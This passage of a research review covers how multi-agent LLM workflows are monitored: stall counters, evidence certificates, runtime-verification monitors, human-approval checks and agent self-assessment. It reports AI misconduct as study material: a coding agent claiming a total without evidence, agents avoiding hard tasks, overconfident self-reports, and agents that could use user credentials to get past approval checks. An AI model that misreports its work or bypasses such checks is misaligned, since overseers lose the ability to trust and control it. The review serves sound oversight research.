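| Count Frequency, 6 equal | 12,000 | 0.850 | 0.775 | +2% | 0.004 |
| Count Frequency, 4 mixed | 1,111 | 0.000 | 0.001 | +6% | 0.864 |
| Count Frequency, 4 mixed | 2,222 | 0.735 | 0.533 | +30% | 0.038 |
| Count Frequency, 6 mixed | 111,111 | 0.100 | 0.092 | +38% | 0.867 |
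| Count Frequency, 6 mixed | 222,222 | 0.847 | 0.568 | +35% | 0.061 |
| Research Job, 4 equal | 4,000 per stage | 0.50 | 0.28 | −28% | 0.066 |
| Research Job, 4 mixed | 1,111 per stage | about 0.55 | 0.45 | +58% | 0.096 |

Average error fell with DIG in nine of the ten settings, but the reduction was statistically significant in only three. In all three, the load was twice the team's combined capacity, and the error with DIG was still above 0.5. Only the result for six equal agents with a load of 12,000 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the ten comparisons.

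The repairs usually took extra time, and even the apparent saving in Research Job is doubtful. Running times without DIG varied so widely that a few very slow runs probably raised their average, and runs with DIG were significantly longer in a rank-based test.

The monitor also found more failures when it made repairs. With four equal agents and a load of 8,000, the average count rose from 2.6 to 9.1. Yang and colleagues explain that repaired runs lasted longer and so exposed more problems, whereas unrepaired runs often submitted incomplete answers. The number of alarms is therefore a poor measure of a workflow's health.

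In a larger demonstration, 20 agents shared a Count Frequency load of 100,000. They produced a valid answer within 70 seconds with DIG, but no result within 120 seconds without it. The system recorded 16 incidents, including eight of repeated effort and four of early termination, but no deadlock. This single case study shows that the method can run at that scale, but not how often it helps.

### Stall counters in deployed systems

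Developers were already using stall counters before DIG and iCORE. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, gave the system's orchestrator two written records. The task ledger holds known facts, facts to find or work out, educated guesses and a plan. The progress ledger holds the orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it considers before each action:

- Is the request complete?
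- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

The orchestrator adds one to a stall counter whenever it detects a loop or a lack of progress. In the original experiments, the team could continue as long as the counter was at 2 or below. If it went above 2, the orchestrator reviewed what had gone wrong, updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan.

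This approach needs no list of obligations or rules of evidence, so it suits tasks whose structure isn't known in advance. Its weakness is that a language model decides what counts as progress. The orchestrator might count five rewordings of a query as five reasonable attempts. A false alarm can also erase useful findings that are missing from the ledger, because all the agents clear their contexts after each new plan.

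The design is now part of a supported product. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced a stable version of "Magentic" orchestration for Python and .NET. Its example allows 10 rounds, 3 stalls and 2 resets, while an example in Microsoft's documentation sets the stall limit to 1. Developers choose these limits, which are not derived from measured waits. The documentation describes automatic replanning after a stall, with optional human review, and warns that performance outside the original Magentic-One design is untested.

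When the subtasks and their order are known in advance, ordinary code can replace the model's judgement. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses similar ledgers for tax cases with a fixed order of subtasks. If a worker's output is incomplete, fails validation or arrives too late, the program retries that subtask up to a set limit, then records the failure. These decisions are reproducible, and the orchestrator needs no model calls to make them.

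### Stalls in a very large coding project

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has described several kinds of stall from its own experiments. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that hundreds of Cursor's agents worked at once on a single project and wrote over a million lines of code.

Cursor's engineers first coordinated the agents through a shared file with locks meant to let only one agent change it at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the effective output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting, even though each wait had a legitimate cause. Agents also failed while holding locks, tried to acquire locks they already held, or changed the file without a lock.

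The engineers then let agents read the file freely but rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This removed the locks, but the agents still worked for long periods without progress. With no hierarchy, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. A monitor that counted each new edit as progress would have missed this stall, because the agents kept making real edits without advancing the difficult tasks.

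Cursor next separated the roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers mostly kept such a team working for days without drifting from its task. These accounts come from a company describing its own system, without a controlled comparison, so they are better evidence of how stalls arise than of how much the new structure reduced them.

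## How can a monitor tell that a decision is unjustified?

A monitor can detect that the school's £18,400 total is unsupported without knowing the correct figure. It needs a rule for what evidence a total requires and a way to check that the evidence exists and still applies.

### What counts as a justified update

Zhang and colleagues treat a change to the work state as justified when it meets three conditions:

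- The change uses an operation that the designers declared, such as assigning or resolving an obligation.
- Everything the change relies on is present and current.
- The validator accepts the certificates that support it.

The coding agent's update meets only the first condition. Resolving an obligation is a declared operation, but the total depends on a price list that does not exist, and the agent supplied no certificate.

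A certificate is valid only if its issuer has the authority to make the claim, its premises are still current, and no later certificate has revoked or replaced it. It must also link to the right obligation and to the action that changed that obligation, so the coding agent could not use a certificate for the chart code to close the obligation on the total. Certificates can rely on other certificates, but not in a circle. Otherwise, the review agent could approve the total because the record listed it as correct, when the record listed it as correct only because the review agent had approved it.

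### The work-soundness score

Work soundness is the weighted share of evaluated obligations whose recorded claims all have valid evidence:

snd(X) = Σ w(q) J(q) / Σ w(q)

Here q runs over the evaluated obligations, and w(q) is the weight of obligation q. J(q) is 1 if valid evidence supports every claim about q that could affect a later decision, and 0 otherwise.

| Obligation | Weight | What the record claims | Evidence | J |
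|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find prices | 0.25 | The search agent holds it and has not finished | The script's assignment and the failed queries | 1 |
| Compute the total | 0.25 | It is done | None | 0 |
| Write the chart code | 0.25 | The search agent holds it and has not started | The script's assignment and the coding test results | 1 |
| Review the report | 0.25 | It is waiting for the other three | A certificate for the wait | 1 |

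The score is 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The stalled search does not lower it, because the record correctly lists the search as unfinished. The poor assignment of the chart code does not lower it either, because the evidence shows who made the assignment and that the search agent can do the work. The score does not measure whether another agent would do the work better.

J is all or nothing, so one unsupported claim about an obligation cancels any number of supported ones. Settled work stays in the calculation as long as a later decision depends on it, so an agent cannot raise the score by marking doubtful work as closed. But a run in which no work has been done also scores 1, because its record contains no unsupported claims. A high score therefore indicates that the claims are supported but does not measure how close the work is to being finished.

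### Why checking each update keeps the whole record sound

iCORE checks each update against only the small part of the record that the update uses, because re-examining the entire record after every step would be slow. An update is "legal" if it stays within that part, uses a declared operation, and provides valid evidence for every claim it creates or changes. If it revokes evidence, it must not leave any claim that rests only on that evidence. The resulting state must also satisfy iCORE's general consistency rules.

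If the initial state is work-sound and every update is legal, every later state is work-sound too. The proof is by induction. Suppose that state Xₙ is sound and a legal update produces Xₙ₊₁. Any active claim in Xₙ₊₁ falls under one of these cases:

- **The update changed neither the claim nor its evidence.** The justification from Xₙ still holds.
- **The update created or changed the claim.** A legal update must supply valid evidence for it.
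- **The update revoked or replaced the claim's evidence.** The claim must have new valid evidence, because otherwise the rules would have required the system to withdraw it, and it would no longer be active.

Every active claim in Xₙ₊₁ is therefore justified, and the same argument applies to the next update. In a system that enforces these rules, work soundness stays at 1. The school could score 0.75 only because a passive observer recorded the total as closed without checking it.

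The result follows closely from the definition of a legal update, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Its practical value depends on how well the software carries out the checks, and revoked evidence is probably the hardest case. If the search agent withdraws a price list, the system must find every claim based on it, including claims other agents made much earlier.

### When the workflow may report a result

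A task can be incomplete even when its claims are supported. Before a workflow reports acceptance, it must meet the conditions for a successful finish described earlier. iCORE also requires that no required part has an unrepaired failure and that no accepted work depends on rejected or unfinished work. Finally, the workflow needs evidence that the accepted pieces fit together, such as a check that the chart and the total use the same price list.

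A workflow may report rejection only when all required work is resolved, valid evidence shows that every required part has failed, and no work under way could repair any of them. A run in which some parts succeed and others fail permanently meets neither definition. Unless the agents repair the failed parts or show that the task no longer needs them, the run can only end as stuck or reach its step limit. Designers who want to deliver partial results would have to define another outcome.

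### How a fully documented error can pass

Suppose the coding agent now does its job properly. The search agent finds a price of £800, and the coding agent runs 23 × £800 = £18,400 in a tool and attaches the output. The school's rule requires a price list and a calculation that gives the same figure, so the validator accepts the certificate and work soundness is 1. But the £800 is for a computer without a screen, and a screen costs another £150, so the correct total is 23 × £950 = £21,850.

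Zhang and colleagues prove that a reported acceptance or rejection is correct if the process is work-sound, the workflow follows the reporting rules, the run reaches a proper end, and the validator is adequate for the task. A validator is adequate if the evidence it accepts always yields a correct output, its evidence of failure always justifies rejection, and it can detect every relevant fault in the process. This definition already contains most of the conclusion, and the theorem does not show how to build such a validator.

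In the school's case, a better rule would require the product description to match the request. Ordinary code could check a model number, but deciding whether a supplier's wording includes a screen might need a language model, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as that model's judgement. The gap also appeared in iCORE's trials, where deliberately weakening the validator made the final answers worse but barely changed the process score.

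### Evidence that expires

A certificate can be valid when an agent issues it and become invalid later. In Repair Verification, one of iCORE's test tasks, the agents produce and check a draft with the value 7, then repair it to produce a final value of 8. Each certificate carries a version number. Once the task requires version 2, a version-1 certificate is stale, even though the check it describes took place and gave the right result at the time.

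The same would happen if the school raised its order from 23 computers to 25. The calculation for 23 would still be correct, but it would no longer support the total. The system would have to reopen the obligation and keep it open until the coding agent supplied a new calculation.

Stale evidence is harder to notice when one agent makes a plan and another carries it out. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a shipping plan based on version 3 of a customer's requirement. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, and ships the order anyway. Both items are the newest of their kind, so a check for outdated copies finds nothing wrong.

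PlanFence stores a link from each plan to the exact inputs behind it. Before an important action, it compares the version of a requirement that the plan used, the version the acting agent holds, and the version the requirement's owner now has. In the shipping case, these versions are 3, 4 and 4. Any mismatch triggers one attempt to replan, and PlanFence blocks the action if the problem remains.

To test how much the stored links matter, the researchers kept an existing validator, S-Bus, unchanged and varied only the evidence it received. S-Bus detected none of 30 conflicts when it lacked the versions on which the inherited plan was based, and all 30 when it had them. The researchers also ran 30 live workflows with five agents each and changed one requirement after planning. An agent that checked only for the latest requirement acted on the stale plan every time, while PlanFence completed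 all 30 workflows correctly. A baseline that kept the same links in a central store did equally well, so the benefit comes from having the links, regardless of where they are stored.

Each of those runs contained a planted change, so the results do not show how often plans go stale in practice. PlanFence also checks only the inputs developers have declared, and a requirement can still change in the short time between the last check and the action.

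Sometimes evidence expires without any recorded event to mark it. For software that continually adjusts a running system, *Approved Too Late* (2026) addresses this by comparing the age of an approval with an estimate of how long the approval should last. The estimate depends on how far the system was from an unsafe condition and how quickly its measurements have been changing.

### Runtime verification

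Runtime verification is an older approach that checks a sequence of events against a formal rule while a program runs. It suits requirements about order and timing, such as "send the report only after the review". It works without a list of obligations but depends on a reliable record of events.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, applies it to agents with a system called AgenticRV. The test case is an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before each action, an external tool called Reelay checks this rule:

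- remediate ⇒ (approval within the last 6 steps) and (checkpoint within the last 3 steps)
- report ⇒ no secret in the report

Each tool request and each successful completion adds one step to the monitor's clock. Approvals and checkpoints count from when they complete, while the rule applies to a repair or a report when the agent requests it. The two runs below are the same except that the agent in run B collects diagnostics twice.

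| Event | Step in run A | Step in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval completes | 4 | 4 |
| First diagnostics complete | 6 | 6 |
| Second diagnostics complete | None | 8 |
| Checkpoint completes | 8 | 10 |
| Agent requests the repair | 9 | 11 |
| Age of approval (limit 6) | 5 | 7 |
| Age of checkpoint (limit 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict | Permit | Reject |

In run B, the agent can obtain a new approval and try again because the rule concerns only the current request. If the rule were "no unapproved request ever occurs", a single blocked attempt would violate it permanently, and the monitor would block later requests even if they were safe. AgenticRV therefore records attempts separately from completed actions.

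The rule for reports relies on a true-or-false label for whether the text contains a secret. Since that label can be wrong, AgenticRV runs a second monitor that reads the text and checks its destination. The system translates each monitor's verdict into "permit" or "reject" and blocks a request if either monitor rejects it. Ferrando tested the two monitors together on seven scripted paths with six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones.

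| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Reelay only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Report monitor only | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

These tests check whether the parts work together, using faults chosen to need both monitors. In four further runs, a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the actions. One run was safe, and the others involved a missing approval, a stale approval and a secret in a report. The monitor gave the intended verdict each time, but Ferrando presents these runs as single demonstrations. They do not measure how often a model breaks the rules or how reliably the system would stop it.

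In a further test, the rule required an approval for the same incident as the report. When Ferrando removed the incident's identifier from the monitor's view, the monitor accepted an approval for incident A as approval for a report about incident B. As in the projection-insufficiency theorem, two histories looked identical in the monitor's view, although the rule allowed only one. Filtering events can also distort the clock. If the monitor in run B had not received the events from the second diagnostics, it would have calculated the approval's age as 5 instead of 7.

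Ferrando proves that such a system prevents every unsafe action under certain conditions. Every action must pass through a checkpoint where the system can hold it, and the system must handle actions one at a time. The monitor must reject every unsafe request, and a rejection or a monitor failure must stop the action. The first condition fails if an agent can reach a tool without passing through the checkpoint.

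AgenticRV also assumes that all events arrive in one central order, which agents on different machines may not have. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) instead limits each agent's rules to events in the causal history visible to that agent. Its monitor has a computer-checked proof of correctness.

### Human approval as evidence

In many workflows, a person is asked to approve actions that are hard to undo. In iCORE's terms, the approval is another certificate, and a monitor has to establish what it covers. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry recording an approval does not identify the version the approver saw, the policy in force or the steps that led to the action.

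Their design stores these details with the approval. Just before the action, a separate program checks that:

- the run passed through the approval step required for its path;
- the reviewer decided under the policy and record that the run is using;
- the item about to go out is exactly the one the reviewer approved;
- any reused or automated decision meets the stated conditions and has a new record of its own.

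Only this program holds the password or key for the action. The researchers warn that common coding agents can often reach the user's credentials, which would let them bypass the check. The researchers also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. The reconstruction shows that the format can represent real decisions, but they did not compare it with an approval system in use.

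Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, tested what happens when an approval becomes invalid before anyone acts on it. In their example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate then raises the loss to $7,200. Their controller separates the approval, a past decision, from an "allowance", the current permission to act. The new estimate cancels the allowance, so the payment waits for senior review.

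The researchers wrote 42 cases as fixed sequences of events, 27 with faults and 15 without. They replayed each case with their controller and with a comparison system that checked each action only once.

| Measure | Single check | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Later-invalidated approvals identified | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Harmful effects among actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 of 23 | 1 of 23 |
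| Actions sent to a person | 5 of 43 | 14 of 43 |

The controller held 14 of the 15 affected actions. The other was valid when the system sent it but became invalid before it took effect, so the controller had to arrange compensation afterwards.

This is weak evidence that the controller is better than its alternatives. The comparison system was built without any way to recheck decisions, and the researchers accept that a simple check of the amount at the time of payment would have caught the $7,200 claim. They also wrote both the cases and the rules. Two of the four use email addresses from a domain named after runtime control, so they probably have a commercial interest in the result. Even in their own test, the controller had the drawback of nearly tripling referrals to people.

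A smaller comparison in the same work used five cases with many irrelevant changes. A version of the controller that cancelled permission after any change did so unnecessarily in all five cases, while a version that tracked only the declared inputs to each decision did not cancel it in any. The second version depends on designers declaring those inputs correctly, because it would ignore a change to any input they left out.

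### Lost approvals and ignored rejections

An approval system can fail by carrying out a rejected action or by never carrying out an approved one. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested for both. They ran the same task twice from the same starting point, once with approval and once with rejection, then checked what had changed in the business data, without using a language model to judge the outcome. The audit covered models, the software frameworks that run agents, and published workflows for the automation tool n8n.

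| What they tested | Approved actions | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Three models on retail tasks | 7 of 300 unfinished | 0 of 300 carried out |
| CrewAI, resuming after a pause | 336 of 672 never carried out | 0 of 672 carried out |
| Google ADK, two approvals in one combined reply | One of the two lost in all 9 cases | Not applicable |
| Published n8n workflows | All 59 carried out | 4 of 59 carried out |

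The models were GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. In most of their unfinished approvals, the model either asked again about something the user had already approved or lost track of it later in the conversation. At least one of the seven was not a clear mistake, because the model asked again when an exchange had a price difference, which the user might well have wanted to know about.

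The frameworks caused the larger losses. CrewAI saved the approval but did not requeue the approved step after certain pauses. When Deng and colleagues repaired that part of the code, all 672 approved actions went ahead. The original failure rate of one half does not estimate how often CrewAI loses approvals in ordinary use, because the tests repeated 42 source tasks under conditions chosen to expose such faults. In Google ADK, sending the two approvals separately avoided the loss.

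Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked whether approval was granted before sending a message, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contained an approval step, so an inspection that looked only for such a step would have passed them. The four make up 6.8% of the comparable workflows, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 16.2%, but the researchers selected workflows whose approval paths were easy to interpret.

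The audit also found the fault that Bhadane and colleagues had scripted, this time in the framework Agno. A person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account, and another authorised payment then used up the reserve. Agno still made the transfer in all four approved cases with each model. A system that never rechecks an approval is a weak baseline, but Agno failed in the same way in this test.

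## How can a monitor tell that work went to the wrong agent?

The chart code in the school's run passes every check described so far. To find the fault, a monitor needs an estimate of how well each agent would do the work.

### Feasible agents, values and gains

In iCORE, an agent is feasible for an obligation if it meets observable requirements, such as having the right tools, permission and availability. A feasible agent may still do the work badly. Designers who have no such requirements can treat every agent as feasible.

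The designers also declare a contribution value v(m, q) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much agent m would contribute to obligation q. Unassigned work has a value of 0. The gain from moving q from its current holder a to agent m is:

gain = v(m, q) − v(a, q)

The tolerance ε is the largest gain that the designers are willing to ignore. An obligation is stable if no feasible agent offers a gain above ε. "Stable" therefore means that no worthwhile reassignment exists, not that the work has stayed with the same agent. Assignment stability is the weighted share of evaluated obligations that are stable:

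astab(X) = Σ w(q) S(q) / Σ w(q)

Here S(q) is 1 if obligation q is stable and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to the school's run. The values are invented, the tolerance is 0.05, and all three agents are feasible for every obligation.

| Obligation (weight 0.25 each) | Holder | Search agent | Coding agent | Review agent | Largest gain | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find prices | Search agent | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
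| Compute the total | Coding agent | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |
| Write the chart code | Search agent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Review the report | Review agent | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 1 |

Stability is 0.75. The coding agent would be slightly better at the review too, but the gain of 0.03 is within the tolerance.

The score compares agents only with one another. If all three were equally bad at writing code, the chart would count as stable no matter which agent held it. By convention, an obligation that no agent can feasibly take also counts as stable. A high score therefore does not show that the team can do the work.

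### Why hindsight does not count

For unfinished work, the monitor uses current evidence, and a gain above ε is a reason to reassign it. For settled work, Zhang and colleagues use the record as it stood just before the assignment.

For example, after the coding agent reports £18,400 as the school's total without a calculation, the designers might lower its value for arithmetic from 0.92 to 0.60, below the review agent's 0.70. The review agent then looks like the better choice, but there was no evidence of that when the script assigned the work. If a monitor judged assignments by later results, almost any failure could make a reasonable assignment look like a mistake. The script can still use the lower value for future assignments.

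The published rule is somewhat inconsistent about which evidence counts. The main definition counts only evidence available when the work was assigned, while an appendix also counts evidence that arrived later, before the work was settled. If the coding agent had failed two similar calculations between those two points, only the appendix's version would count the failures. Designers need to choose one cut-off before the run.

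### The regret bound

Assignment regret is the weighted value that a workflow loses by keeping its current assignment instead of switching to an alternative. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on it. Let the weights add up to 1, and let A be the assignment stability.

- Stable obligations have a total weight of A. Moving any one of them gains at most ε, so together they contribute at most εA.
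- The other obligations have a total weight of 1 − A. Since values lie between 0 and 1, moving any one of them gains at most 1, so together they contribute at most 1 − A.

Adding the two gives:

regret ≤ εA + (1 − A) = 1 − (1 − ε)A

For the school, the bound on regret is 1 − 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.2875. The actual regret is only 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.1075, the gain from the best alternative, which gives the chart code and the review to the coding agent. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which the agent that now has the chart code is worthless at it and the alternative is perfect. A monitor that has the values can calculate the regret directly, so the bound is mainly useful to someone who sees only the stability score.

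The bound also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Workload.** The best alternative gives the coding agent three of the four obligations. The calculation treats each obligation separately, so it ignores the delay this could cause.
- **Interactions between tasks.** *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found that the best model for one role depends on which models fill the others. Two obligations might each be stable where they are, yet go much better if one agent took both. The true gain from such a joint move could exceed the bound.
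- **Switching costs.** Handing over the chart code is cheap because the search agent has not started it. If the code were half written, the coding agent would have to read it or start again. The tolerance allows for some of this cost, but it is the same for untouched and half-finished work unless the designers include handover costs in the values.
- **Errors in the values.** If each value can be wrong by 0.10, a calculated gain can be wrong by 0.20. An obligation that appears stable at a tolerance of 0.05 could then hide a true gain of 0.25. The stability score cannot reveal such errors, as a trial with shuffled values confirmed.

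### State quality, and what the average hides

Zhang and colleagues combine the two scores into one measure, state quality:

quality = (work soundness + assignment stability) / 2

For the school, this is (0.75 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.75. Very different states can have the same quality:

| State | Soundness | Stability | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school's run | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half the work has unsupported claims, but every assignment is good | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
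| Every claim has support, but half the assignments are poor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The middle state is probably the most dangerous for the school, which might order computers based on claims that nobody can check. In the bottom state, the work may be slower or worse than necessary, but its record is reliable. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise reporting both scores alongside the average.

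Separate soundness and stability scores can still miss problems. If the total had a weight of only 0.05 and was the only fault, soundness would be 0.95, stability 1 and quality 0.975, although an unsupported total could make the whole report useless. The two scores also do not show whether the faults overlap. In the school's run, the faults affect different obligations, so only half the work is free of both. If they affected the same obligation, three-quarters of the work would be free of both. A run can also be completely stuck and still have a quality of 1.

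### Asking the agents themselves

All of these calculations depend on the capability values, and the simplest way to get them is to ask the agents. In the contract net protocol, a much older scheme for dividing work among computer programs, a manager announces a task, agents submit bids, and the manager picks a winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for language models in which each bid includes the agent's confidence.

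iCORE excludes self-reports that have no supporting evidence, and recent experiments support that choice. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Separate agents running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work.

The table gives each model's actual success rate and its average estimate after the work. It also gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

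| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Overconfidence can send work to the wrong agent when some agents overestimate themselves more than others. If they all did so equally, the best agent would still make the highest bid. Here, Gemini was the least successful model and the most confident. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, so a manager that trusted raw bids would have given it most of the tasks.

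A designer can correct average overconfidence by comparing past estimates with results (calibration), but this cannot add information that the estimates lack. Gemini's estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, so calibrating them would mostly replace each one with the model's overall success rate of 22%. The other models' estimates before the work were somewhat more informative, but with only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

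Seeing their own failures helps some models more than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for each success and deducting $1 for each failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half, and ran 512 sequences. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more as they gained experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero.

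A change in an agent's confidence partway through a task is not a dependable reason to reassign the task. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's confidence estimates fell during 97% of tasks, and fell slightly more on tasks it went on to complete. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a different set of programming tasks. The two studies used different models and set-ups, and newer models may judge themselves better.

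*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) tested whether calibrated bids can be used to assign work. The system converts each model's stated confidence into an estimated chance of success, subtracts a penalty for cost and slowness, and gives each piece of work to the highest bidder. Each test used two models.

| Test | Best single model | Calibrated auction |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 30 mathematics problems | 89.5% | 93.3% |
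| MMLU-Pro, 2,000 general questions | 68.1% | 71.9% |
| SciCode, scientific programming subproblems | 44.2% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA, answers about scientific papers that met a strict standard | 48.2% | 56.9% |

The AIME difference amounts to little more than one problem, and a planner that divided up the questions may explain part of the gains on AIME and MMLU-Pro. SPIQA and SciCode are better tests of assignment because the researchers left out the planner. The auction helped on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it. It made almost no difference on SciCode, which the researchers attribute to calibrating the bids on competitive programming rather than scientific code.

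### Track records, pilot tasks and learned routing

Past results on similar work are a more direct source of values. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) tested their effect by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose which model should handle each of 2,919 coding tasks. Its choices scored 41.41 when it received only the task description, and 47.74 when it also received the type of coding task and each model's results by type from 7,080 separate tasks. The improvement suggests that Sonnet had chosen poorly partly because it lacked information about the candidates.

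Few teams have 7,080 pilot tasks, and with fewer tasks the tolerance ε has to be larger. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of one kind of task and another on 85%. With 20 pilot tasks each, the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.12, more than twice the true difference of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 would take about 460 tasks per agent. A designer with only 20 results per agent should set ε well above 0.05 or expect many pointless reassignments.

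A learned router predicts from earlier results which model suits a new request. *LLMRouter* (2026) tested seven routers in multi-agent systems, with each router choosing a model separately for each agent's prompt. Averaged over five ways of organising the agents, six of the seven did better than always using the largest model, and the best scored 76.48, compared with 71.48 for the largest model. This suggests that past data can improve assignments. But the largest model may not be the best single choice, and choosing separately for each prompt does not account for the interactions between roles that *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* found.

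### Relying on a coordinator's judgement

Many workflows have no capability values and let an orchestrator decide which agent does what. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such decisions with ideal plans they wrote for 166 office and research tasks. For 77 tasks, the plan was for the main agent to work alone. For the other 89, it specified which kinds of helper to use, for which parts of the task, and when.

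The index multiplies how closely the delegation matches the plan by how well the team does compared with one agent working alone. The comparison covers success, efficiency and cost, and gives 50% when the team and the single agent do equally well. Delegation that matched the plan perfectly but brought no benefit would therefore score 50%. The best of the eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 24.6%, which would correspond to a match of about 49% if its team did as well as a single agent.

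This does not mean that half of its assignments were wrong. The plans favoured parallel work and kept lengthy reading away from the main agent, but a coordinator could reasonably organise a task differently. The task results are easier to interpret. Delegation generally raised costs. Most open models became more successful and efficient with delegation, while the closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, became less so.

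An orchestrator may also delegate badly when it knows little about the subject. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of delegating questions about events before and after the models' training data ended. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. When the orchestrator lacked the relevant knowledge, delegation could reduce accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better using the tools itself. A monitor should therefore include the orchestrator doing the work itself among the alternatives to a poor assignment.

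### Do teams use their most capable member?

Agents could also discuss the work and discover for themselves who is best at it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four different models. Each team discussed a question for four rounds and then took a majority vote. The researchers told some teams which member had the most expertise on each question and left the others to work it out. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from each benchmark.

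| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told | Team told | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Teams that were told who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, while teams that were not told never did. Even the teams that were told scored below the ceiling in the table's last column, which is the score a team would get by always following a member with the right answer. Their shortfalls in the table range from 3.7% to 24.2%. The 6.3% to 41.1% that the researchers report is for the teams that were not told.

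Pappu and colleagues' benchmark results only partly support their conclusion that the main obstacle is using expertise rather than identifying it. On GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap to the ceiling, so identification mattered a great deal. The researchers chose the expert based on how the models performed on each question, which a monitor could not know during a real run.

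Their conclusion has stronger support from two exercises in which teams ranked items for survival after a disaster. One agent received expert information, and the team's error was 56% higher than that agent's in one exercise and 79% higher in the other. Naming the expert did not reduce these gaps, which became 59% and 82%. The teams used older, smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

The transcripts show a possible reason: the other agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. In the moon-landing exercise, teams that did this more had larger errors, while teams that deferred to the expert had smaller ones. These are correlations, but they favour assigning the chart code to the coding agent outright over having it discuss the code with the search agent.

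## How well can a model find errors by reading the transcript?

Most workflows have no declared obligations, certificates or validators, so a monitor can only read the transcript and judge whether the work is going wrong. The monitor is usually a language model, because ordinary code cannot tell whether a paragraph of reasoning makes sense.

### What counts as the decisive error

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and most studies ask the model to find one of them, the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts a mistake as decisive if the run would have succeeded had that action been replaced with a correct one, with everything before it unchanged and the run continuing correctly afterward. If several mistakes meet this test, the decisive error is the earliest.

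Suppose the coding agent wrongly reports the school's total as £18,400 in step 6, the review agent approves it in step 9, and the script sends the report in step 10. Correcting either step 6 or step 9 would have prevented the script from sending the wrong total, so the decisive error is step 6, the earlier of the two.

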